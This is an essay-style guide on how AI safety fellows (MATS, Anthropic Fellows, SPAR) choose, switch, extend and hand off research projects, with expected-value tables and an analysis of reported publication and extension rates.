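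These chances don't account for how much each result would be worth. The table uses illustrative points, with 10 for finishing the main project, 6 for the new one, and 5 for a fallback version with a median completion time of two weeks. Anything unfinished is worth 1 point, for what the fellow can still write up.

| Choice | Points if finished | Chance with 3.5 weeks left | Average points | Chance with 2.5 weeks left | Average points |
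|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the main project | 10 | 24% | 3.1 | 24% | 3.1 |
| Switch to the fallback version | 5 | 87% | 4.5 | 67% | 3.7 |
| Change to a new question | 6 | 62% | 4.1 | 36% | 2.8 |

With 3.5 weeks left, switching to either the fallback version or a new question is better than continuing. With 2.5 weeks left, a new question is the worst of the three options, and the fallback version is only modestly better than continuing. With 1.5 weeks left, the fallback version would have a 28 per cent chance of success and a new question 8 per cent, so the fellow should probably stop and write.

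The answer depends on the points assigned to each outcome. With 3.5 weeks left, continuing would be best if the main result were worth more than about three times the fallback version. It would also be best, at 5.4 points, if a likely extension made the unfinished main project worth 4 points instead of 1. A fellow and mentor who disagree about whether to switch may be disagreeing about the value of the main result or of the unfinished project, so it helps if they state both.

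Waiting a week can also be right if the week will settle something. Suppose a test could show for certain whether the main project will finish in time. In 24 per cent of cases the fellow would continue and earn 10 points, and in the other 76 per cent they would switch to the fallback version, worth 3.7 points on average by then. The average is 5.2 points, more than any choice available now. Few tests are that decisive, but a mentor can still usefully ask a fellow who wants another week what they expect to find out in it.

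### Two accounts from MATS

*How (not) to choose a research project* describes how Garrett, Chu and Johannes, three fellows in an early MATS cohort, dropped two projects in their first three weeks. The first was a general method for turning intuitive concepts such as roundness into precise mathematical definitions, which they hoped to use later on concepts that matter for safety, such as agency. They gave it up after reading a probability textbook and talking to Alex Turner. The second was to improve information theory, the mathematics of measuring information. They dropped it when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI safety researchers, asked for a concrete example of how it would help and they didn't have a good one.

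The team blames its first two choices of project partly on too little feedback from real tests. To test the first method, they would have had to ask people to define toy concepts with it and then judge the results, which would have been slow and noisy. Their third project was to study how reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and whether those changes make the model act more like an agent.

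Their mentor, John Wentworth, had called the first project "the best he's heard yet". The team explains, half-jokingly, that it was among the first he had looked at in their cohort and the others were even worse. He was comparing it with other newcomers' ideas, but the fellows took his praise to mean that the project was good. In a ten-week term, spending three weeks this way would leave about 4.5 usable weeks. A conversation with an outsider helped end each project, and both conversations could have happened in the first few days.

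The team wrote this account right after settling on the third project, so it doesn't cover how that project turned out. A commenter doubted that the team could separate changes in agency from changes in ability or from noise, and advised starting with much smaller models. One of the fellows replied that the team should certainly try the easy version first.

In Team Shard, where Kane was a fellow in early 2026, the mentors set aside just under an hour every Thursday to review the past week's experiments and plan the next week's. Many experiments ended at these meetings, especially during the five weeks of exploration. Kane found it educational but "a little soul-crushing" to learn that he had spent a full day on something that could never have worked. Because the meetings were weekly, fellows could spend about a week at most on a bad idea, and none of them had to call a special meeting to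 admit that something had failed.

In both published accounts, the fellows changed direction early, when they had little work to lose. Fellows who drop a project in the eighth week have less reason to write about it, so published accounts probably make changing direction look easier than it is.

### Why fellows continue with failing projects

One reason is the fear of having nothing to present. In their review of the summer 2023 cohort, MATS staff Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) mention that the final symposium did not include every fellow's work, so fellows could finish the term without giving a talk. The audience scored the talks, with up to 50 points for "what", 30 for "why" and 20 for "style", and the average was 86. No points were reserved for a positive result, so a clear talk about a failed project could presumably do well. Fellows may have more to fear now, because anonymous reviewers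 use the poster to help decide on extensions. But this fear is a reason to switch to the fallback version. In the example above, the fallback gives the fellow an 87 per cent chance of having something finished to show, compared with 24 per cent for the main project.

Fellows also need their mentor's endorsement. Mentors decide or influence who continues at MATS and may also advise outside funders. Rocket and colleagues recognised that this discourages fellows from revealing problems. Kane thinks a mentor's reference matters most to people like him, who arrive without a doctorate or a first-author paper at a leading conference.

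However, hiding a failing project is a poor way to earn that endorsement, at least if mentors use the scale MATS gave them. In summer 2023, MATS asked mentors how well each fellow could notice confusion and "course-correct from unproductive directions". A fellow who could tell they were stuck but couldn't always find a better direction scored 5 out of 10, and one who could usually find and pursue good directions alone scored 7. The average was 7.1. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan et al., 2024) lists knowing when to drop or change a line of research among the skills MATS tries to teach. A fellow will do better on this scale by bringing the mentor both the problem and a proposed alternative. The scale doesn't prove that mentors reward this in practice, because they apply different standards and not all of them answered the survey.

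MATS has tried two ways of getting fellows to talk about their problems. In summer 2023, its coaches kept what fellows told them from mentors and other evaluators. Fellows could speak safely, but coaching was optional, and ten of the 60 fellows accounted for half of the coaching hours. For the next cohort, MATS replaced the coaches with research managers. In a trial with Perez's fellows, the manager held a compulsory weekly check-in, asked each fellow about their main bottlenecks and sent Perez a weekly summary. Perez wished it had started sooner. A compulsory check-in reaches fellows who would not book a coaching session, but they may say less if they know their mentor will hear about it. Fellows should ask at the start what their research manager will pass on.

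The third reason is sunk cost, the tendency to continue because of the time already spent. That time should count only if it produced something useful, such as working code, which shortens both the main project and a well-chosen fallback version. A fellow can test for this tendency by imagining that someone offers them the project today, in its current state and with 3.5 weeks left. If they wouldn't accept it, they probably want to continue because of the weeks already spent.

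Zhang (2023), in *Switch a new project*, reassures a doctoral student who must abandon a project after several years and worries that the time was wasted, saying that changing focus is normal and that scientists are just as productive afterwards. That may hold over a career, but a fellow with three weeks left cannot make up the lost time. People who change topic also usually choose a good moment to do it.

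Persistence is sometimes right, but nobody has a reliable rule for when. After supervising more than 20 papers, Nanda still describes when to double down and when to pivot as "far from settled questions" in *How I Think About My Research Process*. The calculation above isn't a reliable rule either, because it depends on the fellow's estimate of the remaining work, which may be too pessimistic after a bad week.

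### Negative results as output

Some projects fail to find what the fellow expected but still answer the question. Suppose the fellow thought safety training only hides the flattery and that the right prompts would bring it back, but none of the 300 prompts they try on the trained model does.

This is a clean negative result only if the same prompts bring out the habit in a control, such as a model trained to hide its flattery.

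The fellow also needs enough data to rule out an effect that would matter. If the habit reappeared with probability p on each independent prompt, the chance of never seeing it in n prompts would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n. So 300 prompts with no cases suggest that the rate is below about 1 per cent for prompts of that kind, while 30 suggest only that it is below about 10 per cent. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 prompts.

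A clean negative result is worth publishing if other people are likely to try the same thing. Zhang points out that showing a method doesn't apply can be a significant contribution. In AI safety, a lot of this knowledge spreads by conversation, so a public write-up most helps researchers who miss those conversations. A project that ran out of time, or whose code never worked, doesn't produce a clean negative result and seldom deserves more than a page of notes.

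The decision is difficult when the negative result arrives with 3.5 usable weeks left. The fellow could start something new at once, but few readers will believe an unchecked null result. They could instead spend about a week on controls and a few variations, which they would almost certainly finish, leaving 2.5 weeks for something else. A two-week fallback version would have a 67 per cent chance of being finished in that time. In most cases I would do the checks first, because they turn work the fellow has already done into an output.

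 Most mentors would probably agree, unless the fellow badly needs a positive result.

Many fellows feel that they need a paper. Rocket and colleagues found that at the end of the winter 2023–24 cohort, more than 60 per cent still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. Negative results are usually harder to publish at leading conferences than positive ones, so a fellow who needs a paper may reasonably write up a negative result in a short public post and spend the remaining weeks on the fallback version.

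Posts about failed projects can be brief. During a sabbatical, boristhebrave worked on independent projects, some of which produced useful work while others "failed fast". *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (boristhebrave, 2025), a LessWrong post, reports the failures that were still informative, mostly negative results. An independent researcher doesn't have to worry about a symposium or endorsement, but a fellow could write a post in the same format in a day or two.

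Fellows can also plan experiments so that a negative result is more informative. Garrett and colleagues advise against experiments that yield only a yes or no, and recommend ones that researchers can learn a lot from even if the hypothesis is false or badly framed. The fellow studying flattery could record how often it appears at each stage of training and for each type of prompt, not just whether it is there at the end. If there is no flattery at the end, the record may still show when it disappeared. The write-up should also list every version the fellow tried, so that readers can tell whether another version is still worth testing.

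## Extensions and handoffs

A fellow whose research question is still open when the term ends can continue the work, hand it off or drop it. An extension is a further funded period for the same fellow to continue, and someone has to approve it. A handoff passes the unfinished work to other people. Many fellows also continue informally, with no stipend and no promise of the mentor's time, for example by finishing a paper in the evenings after starting a new job.

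Programmes do not always mean the same thing by "extension". SPAR tells mentors that its three months come with "options for extension", but describes no application, review or stipend for the extra time. A mentor who expects a funded extension can plan on six more months of full-time work, whereas informal work may stop as soon as the fellow gets busy. Some organisations support longer research separately. PIBBSS pairs researchers from fields that study complex and intelligent behaviour with AI safety mentors for three months, and in January 2024 it started an affiliate programme for sustained research.

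### How the MATS extension works

MATS fellows apply for an extension near the end of the main term, and selection depends on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their milestones. In autumn 2023 the extension was shorter and harder to fund. It lasted four months, after a main term of only eight weeks, and MATS wanted fellows to use it to turn their projects into publications, usually their first. Fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a good grade for their research plan and, generally, money from an outside funder, whose decision MATS treated as an independent check on the research. The spring 2024 extension had much the same rules.

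By summer 2025, MATS (2025) was offering extensions of six to twelve months and granting them based largely on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the research plan. MATS now describes the extension as fully funded, and reviewers also look at the poster. Applicants should still confirm the terms, because in December 2025 a MATS FAQ page listed extensions of four to six months for which fellows had to find their own funding. That text was probably left over from earlier years.

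Fellows' accounts of the 2024 extension suggest why a longer one might help. Almost all told MATS that after ten weeks they had only just built up momentum and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could judge. They valued the fewer events and the extra time to finish experiments.

At most half of the fellows answered these surveys. Everyone surveyed had applied for the extension and won a place, so the surveys did not cover anyone who finished a project in ten weeks and left. Even with four extra months, about a third of the fellows fell short of their original goals, a third met them and a third exceeded them, so the extra time had not ended the tendency to plan too much.

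MATS now estimates that the extension accounts for about 60 per cent of all the time fellows spend in the programme. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If 100 fellows each spend 12 weeks in the main term and 75 of them, roughly the share MATS reports, continue for 26 weeks, the extension accounts for 1,950 of 3,150 weeks, or 62 per cent. If those 75 continued for a full year, the share would be 76 per cent.

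Mentors usually meet fellows less often during an extension than in the main term. The 2024 fellows found research managers more helpful during the extension than before it, but they advised their successors to prepare for a mentor who might be largely absent. A question that needs an expert's decision every week is therefore a poor one to leave for the extension.

### The changing length of the Anthropic Fellows Program

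Anthropic has changed the length of its programme twice in about a year.

| Call for applicants | Length | Possible extension | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, for a start in March 2025 | 6 months | None mentioned | A first-author or joint first-author paper from every fellow |
| August 2025, for a start in October 2025 | About 2 months | 4 more months | A public output, such as a paper submission |
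| Early 2026, for starts in May and July 2026 | 4 months | Possible, length not given | A public output, such as a paper submission |

The current call, for January 2027, also gives four months. Anthropic did not explain its choice of six months in the 2024 announcement, or the changes in its later calls. The closest it came was in the August 2025 call, where it made the extra four months depend on "how well the collaboration is going" (Anthropic, 2025). Fellows chose projects in mid to late October and learned in mid-December whether they could stay, so they had at most about two months to show that the collaboration was going well.

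The 2025 version still allowed stays of up to six months, but either side could stop after two. This made the offer easier to accept for a fellow with a job to return to, but anyone who planned a six-month project risked having to leave it a third of the way through. With a guaranteed four months, a fellow can safely choose a larger project than in the 2025 version, though a smaller one than in the original programme.

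### Whether a term should contain a whole project

These designs reflect two views of what a term is for. One is that a fellow should choose a question they can answer and write up before the term ends. The other is that the term is a trial, in which the fellow and mentor find out whether a bigger project is worth another six months.

Supporters of whole projects can point out that nobody knows in the first week who will get an extension. A finished result is useful to other researchers and to the fellow's next employer, and the fellow learns how to draw conclusions and defend them. Supporters of the trial can reply that few important questions fit into 6.5 usable weeks, and that a mentor who spends ten weeks teaching a fellow an unfamiliar method benefits much more if the fellow stays. Anthropic has another reason to favor trials, because it says external collaborations have given its teams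 substantial evidence about whom to hire.

The model from earlier sections gives a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose one fellow picks a question with a median duration of four weeks and, if extended, starts a new fifteen-week question. Another fellow picks the fifteen-week question on the first day. Assume a six-month extension provides 20 usable weeks to someone continuing a project and 17 to someone who must find a new one, with the same spread of 0.5 as before.

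| First choice | Not extended | Extended by six months |
|---|---|---|
| Four-week question | 83% chance of finishing it | 83% for the four-week question, then 60% for the fifteen-week one |
| Fifteen-week question | 5% chance of finishing it | 87% chance of finishing it |

Starting the big question early raises its chance of success from 60 to 87 per cent if the fellow gets an extension, but the fellow gives up a small result that was very likely. If three in four fellows are extended and unfinished work is worth nothing, the big result has to be worth about four times as much as the small one to justify starting early. If only half are extended, it has to be worth about five times as much.

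This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trial. It assumes that a fellow who finishes the small question will then find an equally good big one and do it just as well with a mentor who is around less. A fellow who starts the big question during the main term goes through the most confusing weeks when help is easiest to get. The comparison also assumes that both fellows are equally likely to get an extension, but no published evidence shows whether mentors and reviewers prefer a finished small project or a promising large one.

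A fellow can get much of both benefits by choosing a large question whose first part is worth publishing on its own. In the flattery project, the fellow could do the fallback version first, write it up during the main term, and keep the training experiments for an extension, so they would still have a result if they weren't extended.

Some questions can't be divided this way, such as one that needs three months of construction before any experiment can run. A mentor should offer a question like that only to a fellow whose extension is already granted or nearly certain.

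Another solution is to hold the trial before the term, as Nanda does with his research sprint. In winter 2023–24, he took 10 of 30 trainees into the main term. Rocket and colleagues report that the successful pairs then continued their sprint projects, so they spent none of the term looking for one.

#### What each view means for the first week

A fellow who wants to complete a whole project can use the 60 per cent rule in the first week to reject anything too big. A MATS fellow hoping for an extension needs something to show by the time the research plan is due, because the plan comes before the poster and determines much of the case for extending.

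How much the trial reveals depends on how well people judge it. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026), an unsigned MATS analysis that appeared outside its official website, compared research-plan scores with mentors' ratings in three cohorts. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put people in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was 0.23 in the earliest cohort (72 fellows), then 0.11 and 0.06 in the next two. Plan scores were almost unrelated to whether a fellow later published, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.08.

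The samples are small, and the most recent cohort had had little time to publish. The reviewers may also have measured something real that mentors don't rate, such as how clearly a plan explains the danger it addresses. Still, a programme that uses the term as a trial would be unwise to rely heavily on these scores. A fellow with a poor score shouldn't conclude that the project is bad, especially if the mentor wants it to continue.

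#### A fellow who is not extended

A fellow who planned for an extension and doesn't get one can apply for an outside grant. In 2023, many MATS fellows reused parts of their research plans in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund. Other fellows neglected their plans because they didn't intend to extend or already had funding, and some mentors encouraged them to put research first. A good plan can help win an extension, but it also explains the project to a stranger, so these fellows had less to give anyone who might take over the project.

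A fellow should ask their mentor during the first week how likely an extension is, including whether the mentor expects to endorse one and has time for another six months. An encouraging answer is weak evidence by itself, because mentors tend to be generous. In summer 2023, mentors rated their support for fellows' research continuing at 8.1 out of 10 on average.

#### Conference deadlines

Conferences set their deadlines without regard to fellowships. The 2024 NeurIPS deadline was 22 May, which gave fellows who started on 8 January about nineteen weeks, including ten in the main term and seven in the extension. MATS found that such deadlines shaped how fellows worked, and suggested that research managers help match project timelines to the deadlines.

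Fellows in different seasons would have very different amounts of extension time before the same deadline. If the NeurIPS deadline again falls on about 22 May in 2027, a fellow whose term ends on 10 April will be about four weeks into an extension, while one from the autumn term will have had about twenty-two weeks. Even if an extension is certain, the winter fellow would need nearly all the results by the end of the main term, with a few weeks left for polishing. The autumn fellow can treat the main term as a trial and still make the deadline.

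A fellow whose fellowship isn't extended may have to write the paper while working a new job. Posting the results on LessWrong in the last week and submitting to a later workshop is often more realistic than aiming for the next big conference. In the first week, the mentor and fellow should decide where to publish, since a conference paper usually needs more controls and comparisons than a post.

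### What a usable handoff contains

A project may be worth finishing even if nobody extends it. When someone does take it over, a folder of code is seldom enough to continue from. They need to reproduce the existing work, avoid repeating failures and know who can answer questions.

| Part of the handoff | What it should include | Check before the fellow leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Runnable code | The exact package versions, and one command that produces one main result | The successor runs it on a new machine |
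| Data | Raw model responses as well as scores, with a note on where they came from and who may use them | The successor opens the files with their own account |
| Record of failed attempts | What the fellow tried, what happened, and whether they suspect the idea or the code | The successor can say what they would not try again |
| Named owner | One person who has agreed to take the project on or to find someone who will | The owner says so in writing |
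| Agreed authorship | Who will be an author, in what order, and what would change it | Everyone involved has replied |

Fellows are most likely to leave failed attempts out of a handoff note, because a finished repository contains only what worked. If the flattery fellow spent eight days finding out why safety training didn't work with a small dataset, two sentences about it could save the successor those eight days. A fellow who doesn't know whether the idea or the code was at fault should say so in the note, or the successor may abandon a good approach.

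The fellow and mentor should discuss authorship before anyone knows how good the results will be. A simple agreement might make the departing fellow an author of any paper that uses their data or code, and make whoever runs the final experiments and writes the paper the first author. It should also set a deadline, perhaps three months ahead, after which others may take over if the project's owner has done nothing. Without a deadline, a departed fellow who hopes to return to the project can unintentionally block it for a year.

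A full handoff is worth preparing only if there is a reasonable chance that somebody will use it. If preparing one takes two working days and would save a successor three weeks (fifteen working days), it saves time on average when the chance of a successor is above about 13 per cent. Most abandoned side experiments won't reach that threshold, and a page of notes is enough for them. When a mentor can name the next person, the fellow should do the handoff while that person is available to try the code, and before the poster takes up the last week.

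### Documented handoffs

The clearest published example is a failed handoff described in MATS's 2024 retrospective. New fellows were extending a previous fellow's research, but they didn't know that fellow and nobody had introduced them. MATS thinks an early conversation could have saved them several weeks. It doesn't say how it made that estimate, but even two weeks would be nearly a third of the usable time in a ten-week term.

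The new fellows evidently had enough information to build on the earlier research, so what they lacked was probably the author's unwritten knowledge. MATS considers introducing new fellows to earlier authors feasible when one research manager oversees both projects but difficult across whole cohorts, and it expects mentors to point fellows to relevant earlier work. The mentor is therefore the natural owner of an unfinished project, unless the mentor is also leaving.

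With three MATS cohorts a year, old and new fellows can now overlap. An autumn 2026 fellow's six-month extension will run from about 18 December until June, covering the whole winter term. A mentor can put a new winter fellow on the same project so that the two can talk every day. Hobbhahn's monitoring stream already allows this, since earlier fellows may still be working when new ones join. The overlap depends on the earlier fellow getting an extension, so it doesn't help with projects whose only author has left.

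At SPAR, the mentor owns the project from the start and fellows have to write regular reports. This makes it easier for a new team to take over, since the mentor stays and there is some record of the work. SPAR says that many mentors invite fellows back or hire them, which keeps the knowledge with the same people. It doesn't describe a case in which one team of fellows passed a project to the next.

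Anthropic's fellows have passed on finished methods. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked with two Anthropic mentors on open-source tools for tracing the internal steps that lead a model to a particular output. According to Anthropic, other researchers can now use the tools to trace and annotate these steps in supported models, and to test an explanation by changing the model's internal values. Another fellow developed a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's safeguards, after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic says the method became a key part of the stricter protections it applies to its more capable models. Both methods worked, which made them much easier to pass on than a half-tested idea, but Anthropic chose which successes to advertise.

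Public release was possible partly because Anthropic has fellows work mainly with open models and public interfaces. Interns who build on a company's internal systems will usually have to leave their code and data behind, so they have to hand the project off to a colleague on the host team who can still open the files. An intern who hopes to continue the work elsewhere should ask in the first week what the company will let them publish. If the company will allow only the paper, the intern can write the parts that don't depend on internal systems, such as the test questions and scoring rules, as a separate package and seek permission to release it early.

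## How many projects finish, continue or are abandoned

The share of fellows who finish their projects ranges from about a quarter to all of them, depending on what counts as finishing. It can mean presenting the project on the last day of the term, making something from it public within a few months, getting a paper through peer review, or producing a result that other people use. Most of the numbers come from MATS. Some appear in retrospectives that include self-criticism, and others in calls for applicants, where a high rate also helps with recruiting.

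### Presented on the last day

By this test, every fellow in two recent MATS terms finished. MATS (2026) reports that all 87 fellows in the winter 2026 term contributed to the poster session at the closing symposium, and MATS (2025) reports the same for all 98 fellows in summer 2025. Neither figure depends on a survey. Rocket and colleagues noted that the summer 2023 symposium, where fellows gave talks, left out some fellows' work, but didn't say how much.

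The change probably has more to do with the format than with the research. Sixty ten-minute talks would take ten hours, and the 2023 symposium lasted one day, whereas many posters can be shown at once.

A poster can describe a finished result, a null result or an experiment that is still running, so a 100 per cent rate is weak evidence of how many projects reached an answer. It does show that a fellow whose project goes badly will still have something to present. Kane, whose team spent five of its twelve weeks looking for a project, was one of two fellows named on a spotlight talk at the 2026 symposium.

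### Published in some form

MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for its April to July 2024 extension, and none of them dropped out. In a follow-up, MATS reported that around 75 per cent had finished their research and published it in some form, such as a paper, blog post or codebase.

If the publication rate of "around 75 per cent" covers all 36 people, it means 27 of them. But only 18 answered the follow-up survey and interviews, about five months after the extension ended, and the career percentages MATS gives all match whole numbers of people out of 18. For example, 61 per cent (11 of 18) were working full-time on AI safety and 17 per cent (3 of 18) had no job. The publication rate is probably based on the same 18 answers, which would make it 13 or 14 people.

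Anthropic gave a higher figure in its call for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, telling applicants that over 80 per cent of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. It didn't say how many fellows there were, how long they took, or whether "produced" means submitted, posted online or accepted. On an undated page, the University of Chicago advertises the programme to its graduate students in nearly the same words, but limits the claim to "one of our earlier cohorts".

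The narrower wording fits the dates better. When applications closed on 12 January 2026, only one of the cohorts described in the previous section had clearly finished, the six-month one that began in March 2025. Some fellows from the October cohort could still have been in their extra four months. The 80 per cent probably describes people who had six months, so a fellow planning for the current four should expect a somewhat lower chance.

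MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four terms, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46 per cent) responded in the first half of 2024. Of these, 68 per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45 per cent.

"During or since" is a loose test. Someone from the first term had more than two years to publish something, while someone from summer 2023 had less than one. The publication also didn't have to come from the fellow's MATS project, so an alumnus who dropped that project in the sixth week and wrote an unrelated post a year later would count among the 68 per cent.

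These three rates are similar but measure different things. Anthropic counts papers, MATS's extension figure includes code and blog posts, and the alumni survey counts any alignment publication since the fellow joined.

### Passed peer review

MATS's 2024 extension report applies the same figure for peer-reviewed papers, 57 per cent, to two different groups. According to the summary, 75 per cent of fellows published and 57 per cent of those had work accepted at a conference, or 43 per cent of the whole group. But according to the main text, around 57 per cent of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

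The summary's version fits the arithmetic better. No whole number of people out of 18 or 36 rounds to 57 per cent. But if 14 of the 18 respondents published and 8 of those 14 had a paper accepted, the share is 57 per cent, as the summary describes it. This isn't proof, because MATS rounded loosely elsewhere. MATS also doesn't say whether workshop papers count. These are usually easier to get accepted than full conference papers, and MATS lists a workshop deadline in late May among the fellows' milestones.

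These rates leave out the fellows who didn't continue into the extension. The preceding main term, in winter 2023–24, had 63 fellows, of whom 27 didn't continue. MATS didn't report what those 27 published. The table applies the extension rates to all 36 extended fellows and makes two assumptions about the other 27.

| Outcome | Extended fellows (36) | Share of all 63 if nobody else published | Share of all 63 if the others did so at half the rate |
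|---|---|---|---|
| Published in some form | 27 (75%) | 43% | 59% |
| Peer-reviewed paper, if 57% refers to those who published | 15 (43%) | 24% | 34% |
| Peer-reviewed paper, if 57% refers to everyone | 21 (57%) | 33% | 45% |

Half the rate is a guess, but it seems more realistic than zero, since some of the 27 probably finished a paper during a doctorate or a new job. On either assumption, between about a quarter and just under half of the fellows who started the term had a peer-reviewed paper within a year of starting. For a newcomer who needs a peer-reviewed paper to apply for a job, roughly one in three is a better starting estimate than the reported 75 per cent publication rate.

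MATS asked mentors which career outcomes each fellow was likely to be able to achieve within a year "if they wanted to". They judged that 43 of the 56 fellows they evaluated (77 per cent) were likely to be able to publish a first-author paper at a top conference in that time. The other seven fellows that term (11 per cent) were not evaluated.

The mentors' forecast is a judgement of ability, and a fellow who took an engineering job may have been able to write a first-author paper for a top conference. MATS also followed up a few months before the forecast period ended. Still, the number of fellows who published such a paper should be lower than the 15 to 21 in the table, which counts any author on any peer-reviewed paper. Mentors picked their fellows and were probably picturing the year going well, so planning to their forecast would be a mistake for the same reason that planning to a fellow's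 own estimate is.

Nanda reports the highest rate for peer-reviewed papers, a perfect record for his recent fellows at leading machine-learning conferences. Two details bring this closer to the other figures. Fellows often used an optional extension of 3 to 12 months to finish the paper, so the record doesn't show what they can finish in 12 weeks. About eight people reach the main term from an exploration phase, which he planned for about 32 people in the following round. If all eight published, that would be 25 per cent of those who started exploration, plus any others who published from their shorter projects.

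### Used by other people

A result can pass peer review and still go unused, which worries some fellows. One respondent to MATS's alumni survey planned to favour projects that interact with other people's work, to avoid publishing a write-up that gets a few upvotes and is then forgotten.

MATS publishes citation totals, which are a rough proxy for use. It has updated them in three calls for applicants.

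| Call | Researchers | Papers | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the winter 2026 term | 450+ | 115+ | 5,200+ | 32 |
| For the summer 2026 term | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
| For the MATS Residency, August 2026 | 630+ | 215+ | 17,000+ | — |

MATS reported an h-index of 37 in its call for summer 2026, meaning that 37 of the 150 papers, about a quarter, had at least 37 citations each. That is roughly one such paper for every twelve fellows.

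The number of researchers MATS reported fell slightly between the first two calls, so it must have changed whom it counts, and dividing papers by researchers gives only an approximate rate. In August 2026, when MATS launched its longer Residency for experienced researchers, its totals came to about one paper for every three people. Publication rates per fellow could still be much higher, because fellows share papers, the newest fellows have had little time to write any, and many projects end in a blog post that the total leaves out. But the total may include papers that alumni wrote years after their fellowship.

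Citations are concentrated on older papers, too. The average rose from 49 to 79 per paper in the roughly eight months between the second and third calls, and much of that growth must have gone to papers that already existed. A citation is also weak evidence of use, because many authors cite a paper only in a sentence listing related work.

Most fellows work on their mentor's research agenda, so the mentor is often the first person who can use their results. After the winter 2023–24 term, far fewer mentors said that MATS had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributes this mainly to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than a ten-week term could produce. This is one of the few pieces of evidence on project outcomes that doesn't depend on fellows reporting their own success, but mentors are judging against their expectations and MATS gives no number in its text.

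### Continued into an extension

MATS has published extension figures for three terms, with the number of fellows each time.

| Term | Fellows | Applied | Extended | Share of applicants | Share of all fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 33 | 25 | 76% | 42% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 50 | 36 | 72% | 57% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | — | 75 | — | 77% |

The summer 2025 row comes from MATS's call for the following term, where MATS reported that 75 of 98 researchers were continuing for six months. The "approximately 75%" in the 2026 call has no denominator or date, and may be the same figure rounded.

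The rate almost doubled in two years, but this doesn't show that projects got better. More people applied in the second term, while the share of applicants accepted hardly changed from the first. The increase in applications may be because the main term had grown from eight weeks to ten, or because summer fellows had jobs or courses to go back to.

Funding also explains much of the extension rate. In winter 2023–24, 42 fellows asked the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for their extension and 30 succeeded. Another five had arrived with a grant they could use, so 35 fellows had funding for 36 places. The extension rate at that time depended mostly on who had found funding. MATS now pays for extensions itself, so a fellow's chances of extending are much higher than the 2023 rate.

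An extension is also weak evidence of whether the project is finished. A fellow may continue because the first result was good and led to a second question, or because there is no result yet. Almost all fellows in the 2024 extension said they had been far from publishable results when they applied, so most extensions that term were for unfinished work.

Some projects also continue after the programme ends. One alumnus told MATS they had returned to their doctoral programme and were trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a thesis project. Another was continuing their MATS research in the first year of graduate school. The table doesn't show this continued work.

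### Four biases in the figures

Fellows in an extension have already won their mentor's support and, in 2024, outside funding. Their publication rate is therefore a poor guide for a fellow in the first week of the main term, who doesn't know whether they will get an extension. In the example of the 63 fellows, correcting for this selection bias alone could lower the publication rate from 75 per cent to 43 per cent.

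People with good news may be more likely to answer voluntary surveys, though the size of this effect is unknown. The alumni survey's 46 per cent response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 72 answered, and 49 of those had published. The true publication rate would be 31 per cent if none of the other 85 alumni had published and 85 per cent if all of them had. For the 2024 extension, the corresponding limits are 39 and 89 per cent, assuming that 14 of the 18 respondents published.

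The true rate is unlikely to be at either end of the range. Three of the 18 people who answered the extension follow-up were unemployed, so the replies didn't come only from successful participants, and MATS says they matched what its staff had seen and heard informally. But MATS runs the programme, and half the group didn't answer, so the survey can't establish whether the rate is 60 or 75 per cent.

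When several fellows write a paper together, each of them counts as having published. MATS's list of posters from the winter 2026 term has 54 entries for 87 fellows, or 1.6 fellows per poster if no poster appears twice. Nanda's eight fellows work in pairs, so they would produce about four papers in a term if every fellow published.

The difference between counting fellows and counting projects matters most if teams finish more often than people working alone. Suppose a term has five projects with three fellows each and five with one fellow each. If four of the team projects and two of the solo projects lead to a paper, 70 per cent of fellows have published (14 of 20), but only 60 per cent of projects have produced a paper, and only 40 per cent of solo fellows have published. Applicants usually see only the rate per fellow.

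Shared authorship can also hide a failed project. A fellow whose own question led nowhere might spend the last three weeks running controls for a colleague and become the fourth author of the colleague's paper. That is a good use of the time, and the fellow truthfully reports a publication, but a mentor who relies on such reports will overestimate how often questions the size of the fellow's original one work out.

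Papers published after the data were collected bias the peer-reviewed rate in the opposite direction. The 2024 extension ended on 25 July, and MATS's data stop in early December. Conferences take months to review papers, so one submitted in the autumn might well have had no verdict by then, and one rejected in September might appear elsewhere the following spring. The rate would therefore be higher if MATS counted again after two years.

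The longer a paper takes to appear after a fellowship, the harder it is to say that the fellowship produced it. In the alumni survey, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a broad category, and people who enjoyed a programme and owe it part of their career may be inclined to choose it. Fewer reported specific effects. Ten per cent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14 per cent said by one to six months, and 8 per cent said it had made the quality much higher.

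No one can calculate the net effect of these biases from the published data. Selection and shared papers are probably the largest biases for a fellow judging a new project, and both make the published rates too optimistic.

### Abandoned projects

Neither MATS nor Anthropic gives an abandonment rate in these retrospectives, surveys and calls for applicants.

MATS reported that nobody dropped out of the 2024 extension, but fellows can abandon projects without leaving the program. Garrett and colleagues dropped two projects in three weeks. If they had published a paper on their third, they would have counted as three fellows who finished, and the count would not have shown the two abandoned projects. About a quarter of extension fellows had published nothing by December 2024, but that isn't an abandonment rate either, since some of them may have had papers under review.

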